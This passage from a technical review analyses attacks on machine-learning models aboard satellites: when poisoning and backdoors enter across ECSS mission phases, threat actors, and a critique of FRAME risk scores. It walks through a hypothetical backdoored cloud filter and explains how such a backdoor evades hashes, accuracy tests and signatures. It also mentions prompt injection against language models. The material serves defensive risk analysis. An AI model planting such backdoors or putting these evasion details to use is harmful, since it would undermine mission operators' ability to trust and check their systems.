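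The choice affects which defences an engineer finds. The six countermeasures listed for EX-0014.03 include authentication and the encryption of on-board messages, neither of which protects against an attack that uses paint. Adversarial training is not on the list. The most promising item is model-based verification, which compares the spacecraft's behaviour with a physical prediction. If the network always overestimates the distance by 20%, a thruster firing that slows the approach by 5 centimetres a second will look like a change of 6, and the check might detect the error. If the network always adds 2 metres, the change in speed will look correct and the check will miss the error. The Aerospace Corporation also warns that a prediction based only on the compromised sensor may reproduce the attacker's false data, so the check needs a source of data other than the camera.

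## Mission phases: when attacks enter and when they take effect

A pattern meant to mislead a docking camera goes onto the client satellite before launch, but it does no harm until a servicing spacecraft arrives, perhaps years later. A description of an attack therefore needs to include both when the attack enters and when it takes effect. Engineers use the word "phase" for both life-cycle phases and flight stages. A life-cycle phase is part of the project, which runs from the first studies to disposal. A flight stage is part of the journey, such as cruise, rendezvous or landing. The life-cycle phase shows who could have kept the attack out, and the flight stage shows how much time anyone has to respond.

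### Risks and controls from development to disposal

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry associations write common standards, divides a project into seven phases. Phase 0 covers the first studies, phase A feasibility, phase B preliminary design and phase C detailed design. ECSS (1996) called the last three phases production and ground qualification testing (D), utilisation (E) and disposal (F). Launch belongs to phase E.

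Weber and Franke divide the work into development, training and operation, in that order, according to what happens to the model. In development, a team writes the learning program and chooses a base model. The training data usually come from an earlier mission or an earlier part of the same one. They derived 16 risks from known attacks and proposed 22 controls, which the table condenses. The analysis includes no experiments.

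| Period | Risk | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Mission data leak while the team tests its program | Test with less sensitive data, and encrypt or otherwise protect the rest |
| Development | Someone tampers with the base model or the learning program | Review reused code and models, and record where each component came from |
| Training | Mission data are biased or poisoned | Restrict access, and compare the data with separately stored hashes (fingerprints of the files) before training |
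| Training | Text from outside contains false information, or its supplier fails to deliver | Use trusted suppliers, and at least two of them |
| Training | Mission data are in the wrong format or deleted | Give staff clear rules, audit the storage monthly, and keep backups in two places |
| Operation | An attacker copies the model or extracts training data through queries | Hide confidence scores, restrict access and limit query rates |
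| Operation | Spoofed sensors hide a real incident or invent one | Check plausibility, compare ground stations, and guard and monitor the area around them |
| Operation | Adversarial examples cause wrong answers | Use adversarial training, and validate inputs and outputs |
| Operation | Hostile text overrides a language model's instructions | Have a person check its suggestions |
| Operation | A model that keeps learning takes in poisoned data | Allow no unsupervised learning, and keep earlier versions |

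Some of these controls are less effective than they appear in the table. Hashes would not reveal a biased sensor or false readings that were already in the archive. The controls for sensor spoofing mostly protect ground stations, so they would help against false images on the downlink but could not stop a laser aimed at a sun sensor in orbit.

Weber and Franke also place all model tampering in development, even when the attacker changes the parameters after training. Uploading altered weights to a satellite in its fifth year would therefore count as a development attack, although the controls listed for that phase mostly apply before launch. The operator would also need to protect the uplink.

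In ECSS terms, development and training usually fall in phases C and D, and operation in phase E. Weber and Franke have no category for disposal. ECSS's *Security in space systems lifecycles* (2024) covers the whole project. It requires suppliers to present a security risk analysis at six reviews, from the system requirements review in phase B to the operational readiness review at the end of phase D. Reports on audits, vulnerability assessments and penetration tests (simulated break-ins) are due at the last three. The annex of common threats includes corrupted data and tainted supplies but not attacks on machine learning, so a project could deliver every document on time without anyone checking for poisoned labels.

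ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) fills part of this gap. ECSS advises teams to consider adversarial testing for each application and to repeat their tests after compressing a model to fit the flight computer. The guidance is optional and excludes the most critical software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe that no other safeguard would prevent. ECSS also left out on-board training as unlikely in the near future, but SpIRIT and the Moon-tracking CubeSat have now retrained models in orbit. ECSS (2025) lists a full standard for machine-learning software, which was apparently still in preparation in October 2025.

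### When each attack enters and when it does harm

The next table maps the attack categories to the ECSS phases, assuming that the team has no model before phase C. "Entry" means the attacker first alters the system or takes something from it, and "harm" means the mission or its owner suffers the effect.

| Attack | 0, A, B: studies and early design | C: detailed design | D: building and testing | E: operation | F: disposal |
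|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, including backdoors planted through data | Entry | Entry | Entry | Entry, harm | Entry, for a later mission |
| Model tampering, including backdoors planted in the weights | – | Entry | Entry | Entry, harm | Entry, for a later mission |
| Evasion | – | – | – | Entry, harm | – |
| Sensor spoofing from outside | – | – | – | Entry, harm | – |
| Sensor spoofing by a supplier's component | – | Entry | Entry | Harm | – |
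| Model extraction | – | – | Entry, harm | Entry, harm | Entry, harm |
| Leakage of training data | – | Entry, harm | Entry, harm | Entry, harm | Entry, harm |
| Resource exhaustion through inputs | – | – | – | Entry, harm | – |

Poisoning can enter earliest because the archive of training data may be older than the project. Most harm occurs in phase E (operations), when the people who could have stopped an attack that entered early may have finished their contracts. Theft, however, causes harm as soon as it happens because the owner loses the secret, even if nobody uses it for years.

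An attack enters when it reaches the target system, not when the attacker starts preparing it. An attacker might spend years studying a similar model and designing a pattern for a client satellite, but the pattern enters the servicer's system only when the servicer's camera records it. Before launch, the servicer's reviewers could search every file and find no trace of the pattern, so they could only test how well the model withstands such patterns in general.

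### One backdoor, from the archive to the trigger

Suppose a contractor stores the training images for a satellite's cloud filter. In phase C, an attacker adds 200 cloud-free images that all show the same roof marking and are labelled "cloudy". The team trains the model, tests it, compresses it for the flight computer and signs the file. The filter works well for three years in orbit. Then someone paints the marking on a roof in a port, and the satellite begins to delete cloud-free images of the port.

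| Check | Last point at which it could catch the backdoor | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes of the training data | Just before training | Someone calculated the hashes before the attacker added the pictures |
| Looking through the images and labels | Just before training, to keep the backdoor out of the model | The reviewer notices clear pictures labelled "cloudy" |
| Measuring accuracy | The final test of the compressed model before launch | The test pictures contain the marking |
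| Searching the weights for a trigger | Any time before the marking appears, using a copy on the ground | The search can reconstruct the trigger |
| Verifying the signature | Never | The backdoor was already in the file when the team signed it |
| Reviewing rejected pictures | The first review after the marking appears | The satellite has kept some of the pictures |

The accuracy test has almost no chance of detecting the attack. If the port appears in 2 of 10,000 test pictures, getting both wrong lowers the score by only 0.02 percentage points. ECSS recommends a more sensitive version in which the team scores an important subset separately, such as clear pictures of ports. This would expose a filter that rejected every picture of the port, but not one that rejects the port only when it has the marking, because no port has the marking yet.

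A careful attacker could also get past the people who check the labels. Software usually shrinks an image before a neural network receives it, and Weber and Franke describe camouflage attacks that exploit this step. The attacker arranges the pixels so that the image shows one thing at full size and another when shrunk. To catch this, a reviewer would have to look at the image at the size the model receives.

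Compressing a model changes its file, so the team has to sign it again. Compression can also change the model's behaviour. An attacker might design a backdoor that stays inactive until the team compresses the model. Tests on the original model would then be poor evidence of how the compressed version will behave in flight.

After launch, an audit of the archive or a search of the weights could still find the backdoor, and the operator could replace the model if the uplink has enough capacity. Once a reviewer finds a wrongly rejected picture, a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, might highlight the roof.

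### Updates and disposal

Reviewers approve a particular model trained on particular data. An update replaces the model, the data or both, so the approval no longer covers what is running on the satellite. Even retraining on the same data with the same settings can produce a different model, because training usually involves randomness.

ECSS requires projects to test every update, verify its authenticity, and re-evaluate the security controls whenever someone replaces or upgrades a component. But the schedule of security documents ends with the operational readiness review, so a project has to decide who will conduct an equivalent review when it uploads new weights in the fourth year.

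Testing an update before use is much harder if the satellite retrains itself, because the new weights exist only in orbit. A signature on the labels it receives would not show that they are correct. For onboard training, ECSS suggests checking the data's health automatically or regularly downloading samples for review on the ground. A satellite could also carry a small set of test images loaded before launch and reject any new model that scored worse on them. This check would stop crude poisoning but probably not a backdoor.

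Defensive models bring the same risk. *Securing Space Systems* (Hammadeh, Lüdtke and Felderer) recommends retraining anomaly detectors on recent telemetry as a mission learns from attacks. Retraining while an intruder is still active could teach the detector to ignore the intrusion.

Hammadeh and colleagues advise operators to disable the ground link and wipe the payload's storage at the end of a mission. The operator has to wipe the storage first, since a satellite without a link can't receive the command. A spacecraft that fails suddenly, as SpIRIT did, may never receive either command. Its storage would then remain intact, although few attackers could reach it.

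The copies on Earth are much more exposed. Training images, weights and logs may remain on contractors' servers, and a test model of the spacecraft may still hold the flight software. An attacker could still use stolen weights against sister satellites. Poisoned data in the archive can also affect later missions, because new models often learn from old missions' data. False readings that did no harm during one mission could end up in the training data for the next one's fault detector.

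### Landing and routine imaging

During flight, how much ground controllers can help depends partly on their distance from the spacecraft. The delays below are the minimum set by the speed of light and exclude time for processing or relays.

| Location | Distance from Earth | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, directly overhead | 500 km | 1.7 milliseconds | 3.3 milliseconds |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
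| Moon, average | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, near its closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, near its farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, signals took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent through the atmosphere took about 7 minutes. When controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had already been on the ground for about 4 minutes. A command sent then would have arrived almost 16 minutes after touchdown.

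An alarm that only alerts ground controllers is therefore useless during such a landing. Hammadeh and colleagues make the general point that detecting an attack within one second gains almost nothing if the response takes hours. The spacecraft has to respond by itself. The ECSS handbook describes a safety cage, which limits what a model can do. Other software runs alongside the model and takes over before the model's output leads to a dangerous state. In orbit, a spacecraft usually enters safe mode when something may be wrong. A lander 30 seconds from touchdown cannot do this, so its designers must decide in advance how it will land without the model.

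Other flight stages allow more time to respond to an attack. During rendezvous, a spacecraft may be able to stop and back away. A cruise to Mars lasts for months, so an attacker has time to insert altered weights, but the operator also has time to retest the landing software.

A mission phase can also be too short for people to intervene, even when the vehicle is nearby. A Falcon 9 booster descending to a drone ship, an uncrewed landing platform at sea, is only milliseconds away by radio, but its final burn lasts roughly half a minute, too short for a person to diagnose an attack and correct it.

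Thummala and colleagues use this landing to show how a mission's purpose determines the threats it faces. They argue that the main adversarial threat would be to the computer vision that guides the rocket, because an attacker could alter the markings on the ship. They cite no evidence that the rocket is guided this way. SpaceX has not published a complete list of the booster's sensors, but according to public descriptions, it navigates by satellite positioning and inertial sensors, with a radar altimeter to measure its height near the deck. The ship holds its position at agreed coordinates, and the booster flies to them.

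If these descriptions are complete, the claim is wrong for Falcon 9, because different paint would not divert the rocket. False positioning signals or a ship in the wrong place would be more dangerous. Both would be conventional attacks unless the attacker designed them to exploit a learned model. The argument by Thummala and colleagues would still apply to a vehicle that finds its landing site with a camera and a learned model.

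In routine imaging, a wrong answer usually loses one picture, and people can review the model's decisions later only if the satellite keeps some of what it rejects. Suppose it sends down thumbnails of a random 5% of its rejected pictures. After the backdoored filter has rejected 20 clear pictures of the port, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance reaches about 90% after 45 pictures, which take about four and a half months to collect if the satellite photographs the port every three days. An operator who cares most about a few places could instead keep a thumbnail of every rejected picture of those places, and a reviewer could then notice the problem after the next ground pass.

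## Threat actors and risk scores

Operators can't guard every archive, supplier and sensor equally well, so before launch they have to work out who would want to attack and who could. A reviewer faces the same questions after finding that a filter has rejected clear pictures of one port. Two papers on machine learning in space list the likely attackers. Weber and Franke name eight threat sources, while Shigol and colleagues sort attackers into six tiers and then score the risk of particular attacks.

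### Eight sources and six tiers

| Weber and Franke | Shigol and colleagues |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored actors | Tier 6: state-sponsored actors |
| Organised crime | Tier 5: organised crime |
| Compromised insiders | Tier 4: insiders |
| Terrorists, who also stand for activists and amateurs | Tier 3: terrorist groups, and tier 1: individuals and activists |
| Competitors | Tier 2: commercial competitors |
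| Professional hackers | No exact match |
| Human error | None |
| Environmental factors | None |

Weber and Franke started from EBIOS, a French risk management method. They did not treat activists and amateurs as separate groups because both have skills and resources similar to those of terrorists and differ mainly in motive. This is reasonable for choosing defences but less so for estimating harm, because an amateur may stop after getting in, while a terrorist group would go on to cause damage.

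The tier numbers are an unreliable measure of skill. Shigol and colleagues describe tier 1 as low-skilled and tier 6 as advanced, but they place terrorists above competitors, even though a company that builds satellites would usually know far more about the satellites' models than a terrorist group would.

EBIOS does not cover human error or environmental causes. Weber and Franke added them because they were assessing risks to a mission, and a deleted archive delays training whether the deletion was accidental or deliberate. For seven of their 16 risks, they list an unintentional cause, such as an employee reusing unsafe code from the internet or a failing sensor biasing the data. Shigol and colleagues ask who would attack and why, so their tiers leave out causes without a motive. An investigator still has to consider such causes, because a mislabelled image looks the same whether the labeller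 made a mistake or was bribed.

### Insiders have access, but their motives vary

Most names on the two lists suggest what the attacker wants, but "insider" describes only the attacker's position. In Shigol and colleagues' tier 4, insiders are operators, contractors and suppliers' staff who misuse legitimate access for money, under coercion or out of conviction. Weber and Franke define insiders more narrowly, as people who take money to help outside attackers. Their definition replaced the EBIOS category "avenger" and leaves out an employee who sabotages a model out of anger.

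If a foreign intelligence service pays an engineer to relabel training images, the attacker is an insider and the attack is state-sponsored. A register that allowed only one label per incident would omit one of these facts, so it should record the attacker's access and motive separately. The distinction also matters for defence. An outsider with stolen credentials has an insider's access. Limiting what a single account can change would hinder both attackers, but vetting staff could stop only the engineer.

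Insiders appear in 11 of Weber and Franke's 16 risks, more than any other threat source. This is partly because Weber and Franke expect outside attackers to take the easiest route, which is often to recruit someone who already has access.

### What each attacker would need

The next table pairs the actors on both lists with the access that each kind of attack requires. None of these pairings has a publicly confirmed case aboard an operating spacecraft.

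| Actor | Poisoning or tampering | Evasion | Sensor or downlink spoofing | Extraction or data leakage | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | A break-in at a supplier or training server, and months of preparation | A good substitute model, and control of the scene or signal | A strong laser with precise tracking, or a spacecraft nearby | A break-in that reaches the model's file or interface | A substitute model, and a way to send inputs |
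| Criminals and professional hackers | Stolen credentials or a bribed employee | A stolen or substitute model, and a way to alter inputs | A cheap transmitter near a ground station | Stolen credentials, and time to send queries | Many infected user terminals |
| Competitors | A role as supplier of data, parts or a base model | Similar data for a substitute model, and control of the scene | A cheap transmitter near a ground station | A customer account, and money for queries | A customer account that accepts chosen inputs |
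| Activists and terrorists | An outside data source that the operator trusts, or a sympathetic employee | A published model, and an object in the scene | A cheap transmitter near a ground station | An interface open to the public | An open interface or infected terminals |
| Insiders | Existing access to data, labels or weights, and little money | Access to images before the model reads them | Access to a sensor or its software before launch | Existing access to the model | Permission to submit inputs |

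The spoofing column covers attacks that differ widely in difficulty. Weber and Franke assign sensor spoofing to all five kinds of outside attacker because the radio equipment is cheap. They base this on the experiment with false fires on the downlink, but the same equipment could not present a false Sun to a sensor in orbit.

### Who would poison a model?

Weber and Franke list compromised insiders as the only threat actors for poisoned mission data. They accept that an outsider could break in and change the data, but think recruiting an insider would be easier. Shigol and colleagues link poisoning to commercial competitors, who might want a rival's satellite to perform badly or launch late.

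The two papers disagree partly because one describes the attacker's access and the other the motive. A competitor who bribes a contractor to relabel images would fit both descriptions. The practical advice still differs, since an operator worried about insiders would restrict access to the archive, while one worried about competitors would also check who owns its suppliers.

The threat actors Weber and Franke name depend on whether the data is internal. For text collected from outside, they name professional hackers and states, and for a base model with altered parameters they add competitors. Some missions mix internal and external data, as SpIRIT did with its weather labels, and an attacker may not need an insider to reach the external data.

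The link to competitors is weaker, because Shigol and colleagues' tiers include insiders who plant backdoors and states that poison data by stealth. Their discussion also links evasion to states, and data extraction to activists and organised crime, but in their tiers competitors steal models and states carry out model inversion. Low-skilled activists would probably struggle to reconstruct training data from the outputs of a satellite's model. Neither paper supports its pairings with a real attack on a space model, so the pairings are informed guesses about who would benefit.

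### What attackers are known to have done

States have the best-documented record of attacking space systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Satellite communications cybersecurity* describes how attackers disrupted Viasat's KA-SAT network in 2022. They entered a management network in Turin through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent destructive software to tens of thousands of modems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground* attributes the attack to Russia. An attacker with similar access to a satellite operator could send altered model weights to its satellites, but the Viasat attackers disabled modems and did not tamper with a satellite.

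Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom* mentions that Starlink terminals were jammed in Iran and that a Russian satellite reportedly manoeuvred close to European ones to spy on them. A spacecraft that can follow another might also be able to shine light into its sensors, but the article reports no such attack.

Some states have used AI to prepare for attacks. In the Space.com article *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Clémence Poirier of ETH Zurich recalls that the Russian group Fancy Bear used language models to research satellite communications and radar. She knew of no AI-enabled attack on a space system, and using AI in an attack is different from attacking an onboard model. In the same article, Andrzej Olchawa, a space security engineer, says that language models now help people with no background in spaceflight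 to interpret telemetry and command formats. If so, the gap in knowledge between the lower and upper tiers of the actor lists is shrinking.

Activists have mostly used simpler attacks. *Космические пираты уже за углом* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, cites 237 cyber operations during the confrontation between Israel and Iran in 2023–2025. About 71% flooded websites and online services with traffic, and the targets included defence companies and NASA. Such attacks show that activists are willing to target the space sector, but they require none of the skills needed to mislead a model.

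There is less evidence on criminals. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists financially motivated criminals among the threats to space systems, along with state-linked groups, activists and careless employees. ENISA also describes a hypothetical scenario in which someone plugs a USB drive into a satellite during assembly or transport. This would be enough access for model tampering.

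Researchers appear on neither list, although they have carried out every demonstrated attack on a space-related model described so far. According to Dark Reading's *Space*, several teams also hacked a CubeSat at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. Researchers' work shows what is possible with the access they had, but it gives little indication of which hostile groups would attempt such attacks.

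*Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (Ear, 2025) provides the broadest record, covering 108 real attacks on space systems. The attacks fall into eight types: denial of service, data corruption or interception, high-powered lasers, jamming, seizure of control, signal hijacking, eavesdropping and spoofing. None of these types is specific to machine learning, but the attacks could still include some on models, because data poisoning could count as data corruption.

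Many of these records are also too incomplete to settle such questions. In 1998 the X-ray satellite ROSAT turned its sensor towards the Sun and suffered permanent damage, and it is still debatable whether a cyberattack was the cause. Ear had to fill in five missing steps, which had 2, 3, 4, 6 and 3 possible techniques, giving 432 plausible versions of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine says the public record probably understates the problem, because operators log incidents as anomalies and governments classify them as secret.

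### How FRAME calculates a risk score

Shigol and colleagues go beyond naming actors and give attacks scores out of 10. They adapted a method that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, developed for machine-learning systems in general. The system's owner chooses one threat actor and fills in a questionnaire about how easily that actor could, for instance, change the training data or see the model's answers. FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1, then scores each attack in four steps:

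1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the ratings for everything the attack depends on, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
2. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by the attack's success rate in published research. If the attack can be digital or physical, with likelihoods *L*₁ and *L*₂, the combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − *L*₁)(1 − *L*₂).
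3. **Impact.** It combines the severity *s* of each possible harm as 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) and so on. The equation in the paper appears to omit the first "1 −", but without it the impact would fall as the harm grew.
4. **Score.** It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by 10.

Suppose an attack has a digital feasibility of 0.5 and a published success rate of 80%, which gives a likelihood of 0.4. If its physical version has a likelihood of 0.2, the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Two possible harms with severities of 0.5 and 0.8 give an impact of 0.9, so the score is 4.7.

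The success rates come from papers that a language model read and summarised. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the resulting records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. When no paper matches the system, FRAME uses less similar papers and gives them less weight. Shigol and colleagues added research on satellites, but much of it consists of simulations.

### Weights for segment, orbit and owner

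The satellite version adds three weights, and a higher value means that an attack is more feasible:

| Segment where the model runs | Orbit | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| User: 1.0 | Low: 1.0 | Private or research: 0.8 |
| Ground: 0.7 | Medium: 0.8 | Commercial: 0.5 |
| Payload: 0.4 | Geostationary: 0.7 | Government: 0.2 |
| Bus: 0.1 | | |

Shigol and colleagues describe the weights as heuristics for comparison, not measured probabilities. Some outside evidence supports the general direction of the weights. Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026) reports that 170 French space companies in a survey scored an average of 705 out of 1,000 for security, compared with 725 across all sectors. Antoine Hautin, of the cybersecurity association behind the survey, says that most documented attacks hit the ground segment and that start-ups are much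 weaker than large, established firms. But the weights do not distinguish start-ups from large firms, and it is unclear whether a start-up would count as private or commercial.

A more basic problem is that the segment weights depend on where the model runs, while an attack may enter somewhere else. A model on the bus gets a weight of 0.1 even if its training images are stored on a ground server, where the weight would be 0.7. The location of the finished model may be a fair guide to access for evasion, but not for poisoning before launch.

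Shigol and colleagues treat the weights as part of feasibility but do not publish the equation that combines them with FRAME's other factors, so it is also unclear how the weights affect the score. The obvious method would be to multiply them by the other ratings, but then the orbit weight would almost entirely cancel out. Suppose three attacks on one satellite have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Each is five times the next, so after the logarithm and rescaling they become 1, 0.5 and 0. Moving the satellite to geostationary orbit would multiply all three feasibilities by 0.7. Their ratios would stay the same, and so would the rescaled values, apart from a slight effect of a tiny constant that FRAME adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

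The weights can't simply multiply the finished score either, because that would cap models in geostationary orbit at 7, and one in this study averages 9.03. Either the weights have almost no influence on the score, or they are applied by a rule that the paper doesn't state.

### Five cases and their scores

Shigol and colleagues applied the method to five published designs. The table gives the average score of the attacks that ranked in each design's top five. A dash means that no attack of that kind ranked there.

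| Case | Model's task | Where it runs | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Avoid jamming by changing channels | On board, low orbit | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| B | Direct a satellite's radio beams | On board, geostationary orbit | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| C | Assign beams and frequencies | Payload in the text, ground in the chart | 8.93 | – | – |
| D | Detect interference in radio traffic | Ground | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
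| E | Detect faults in telemetry | Not specified | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

The most common poisoning attack was in the top five for four cases, with an average score of 8.42, and the most common evasion attack was in the top five for two, with an average of 7.99. With both, the attacker sees only the model's decisions and improves the attack by trial and error.

The first attack, which FRAME calls "model poisoning", is model tampering, because Shapira and colleagues list control of the model's parameters as a requirement. The name could mislead an operator into reading 8.42 as a warning about bad training images and spending money on checking labels, when the score concerns access to the weights.

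The averages of 8.42 and 7.99 also cover different sets of cases. If the tampering attack had scored 6 in the case where it missed the top five, its average over all five cases would have been 7.9. The evasion average would probably fall too if its three missing cases were included, so we can't tell from the published figures which attack is worse overall. In case D, the averages by attack type are in the opposite order, with 8.65 for evasion and 7.40 for poisoning.

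Counting only the top five also distorts the comparison between kinds of harm. Suppose a system's privacy attacks score 8.7, 3 and 2, and only the first reaches the top five. The table would show 8.7 for privacy, although the three average 4.6. This may explain why privacy scores higher than integrity in case D, even though the paper concludes that privacy attacks matter less. FRAME's list of attacks also favours integrity, because integrity attacks make up about half of its entries and so have more chances to reach a top five.

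Case B, in geostationary orbit, scores higher than case A, in low orbit, although the orbit weights give attacks in low orbit a higher feasibility. Both scores may still be correct, because the two models do different work and their owners may have given different answers about access and harm. But because of these differences, the scores can't be used to measure how much orbit matters. That would require scoring the same model, with the same owner and attacker, in both orbits. The scores also fit poorly with one of the paper's main findings, that anti-jamming and telemetry fault detection (cases A and E) are especially vulnerable, because those cases have the two lowest integrity scores.

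### What the sensitivity analysis tested

Shigol and colleagues tested the weights by recalculating the scores with other values. One scenario widened the gap between the orbits' weights by lowering the geostationary weight from 0.7 to 0.4, and another narrowed it by raising that weight to 0.9. The scores changed, but integrity attacks such as model poisoning ranked highest every time.

The test shows that the ranking of attacks doesn't depend on the exact orbit weights, but it was easy to pass because every attack on a satellite shares the same orbit. Changing that weight may raise or lower all the scores together but can hardly change their order. A harder test would vary the inputs that differ between attacks, such as the published success rates and the owner's answers about harm. Several engineers could also fill in the questionnaire independently to show how much the scores depend on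 who answers. Shigol and colleagues call for surveys and expert feedback to calibrate the weights.

Three specialists rated the original FRAME's accuracy at about 9 out of 10 on average, but they had already seen the rankings when they judged them, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. They also suggested a question about how many queries an attack needs. The three new weights do not measure this number, which would matter a great deal for a satellite that is in contact for only minutes at a time.

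SPARTA has comparable scores for the likelihood and impact of each attack technique. The Aerospace Corporation calls them notional, and Ear describes them as a starting point that engineers should adapt to their own mission. The satellite version of FRAME is best used in the same way.

Shigol and colleagues don't say which threat actor they assumed in any of their five cases, although FRAME requires one for each assessment. This is the most important input missing from their paper. The original study by Shapira and colleagues shows why it matters. For a satellite model that directs radio beams, they assumed an attacker who had infected user terminals on the ground. Evasion ranked first, with a score of 7.389, and model poisoning was not in the top five. This makes sense because someone who controls only user terminals can send misleading traffic but has no obvious way to change the model's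 weights. For an engineer at the company that supplies the model, the order could easily be reversed. Shapira and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with those for cases B and C because the system is different.
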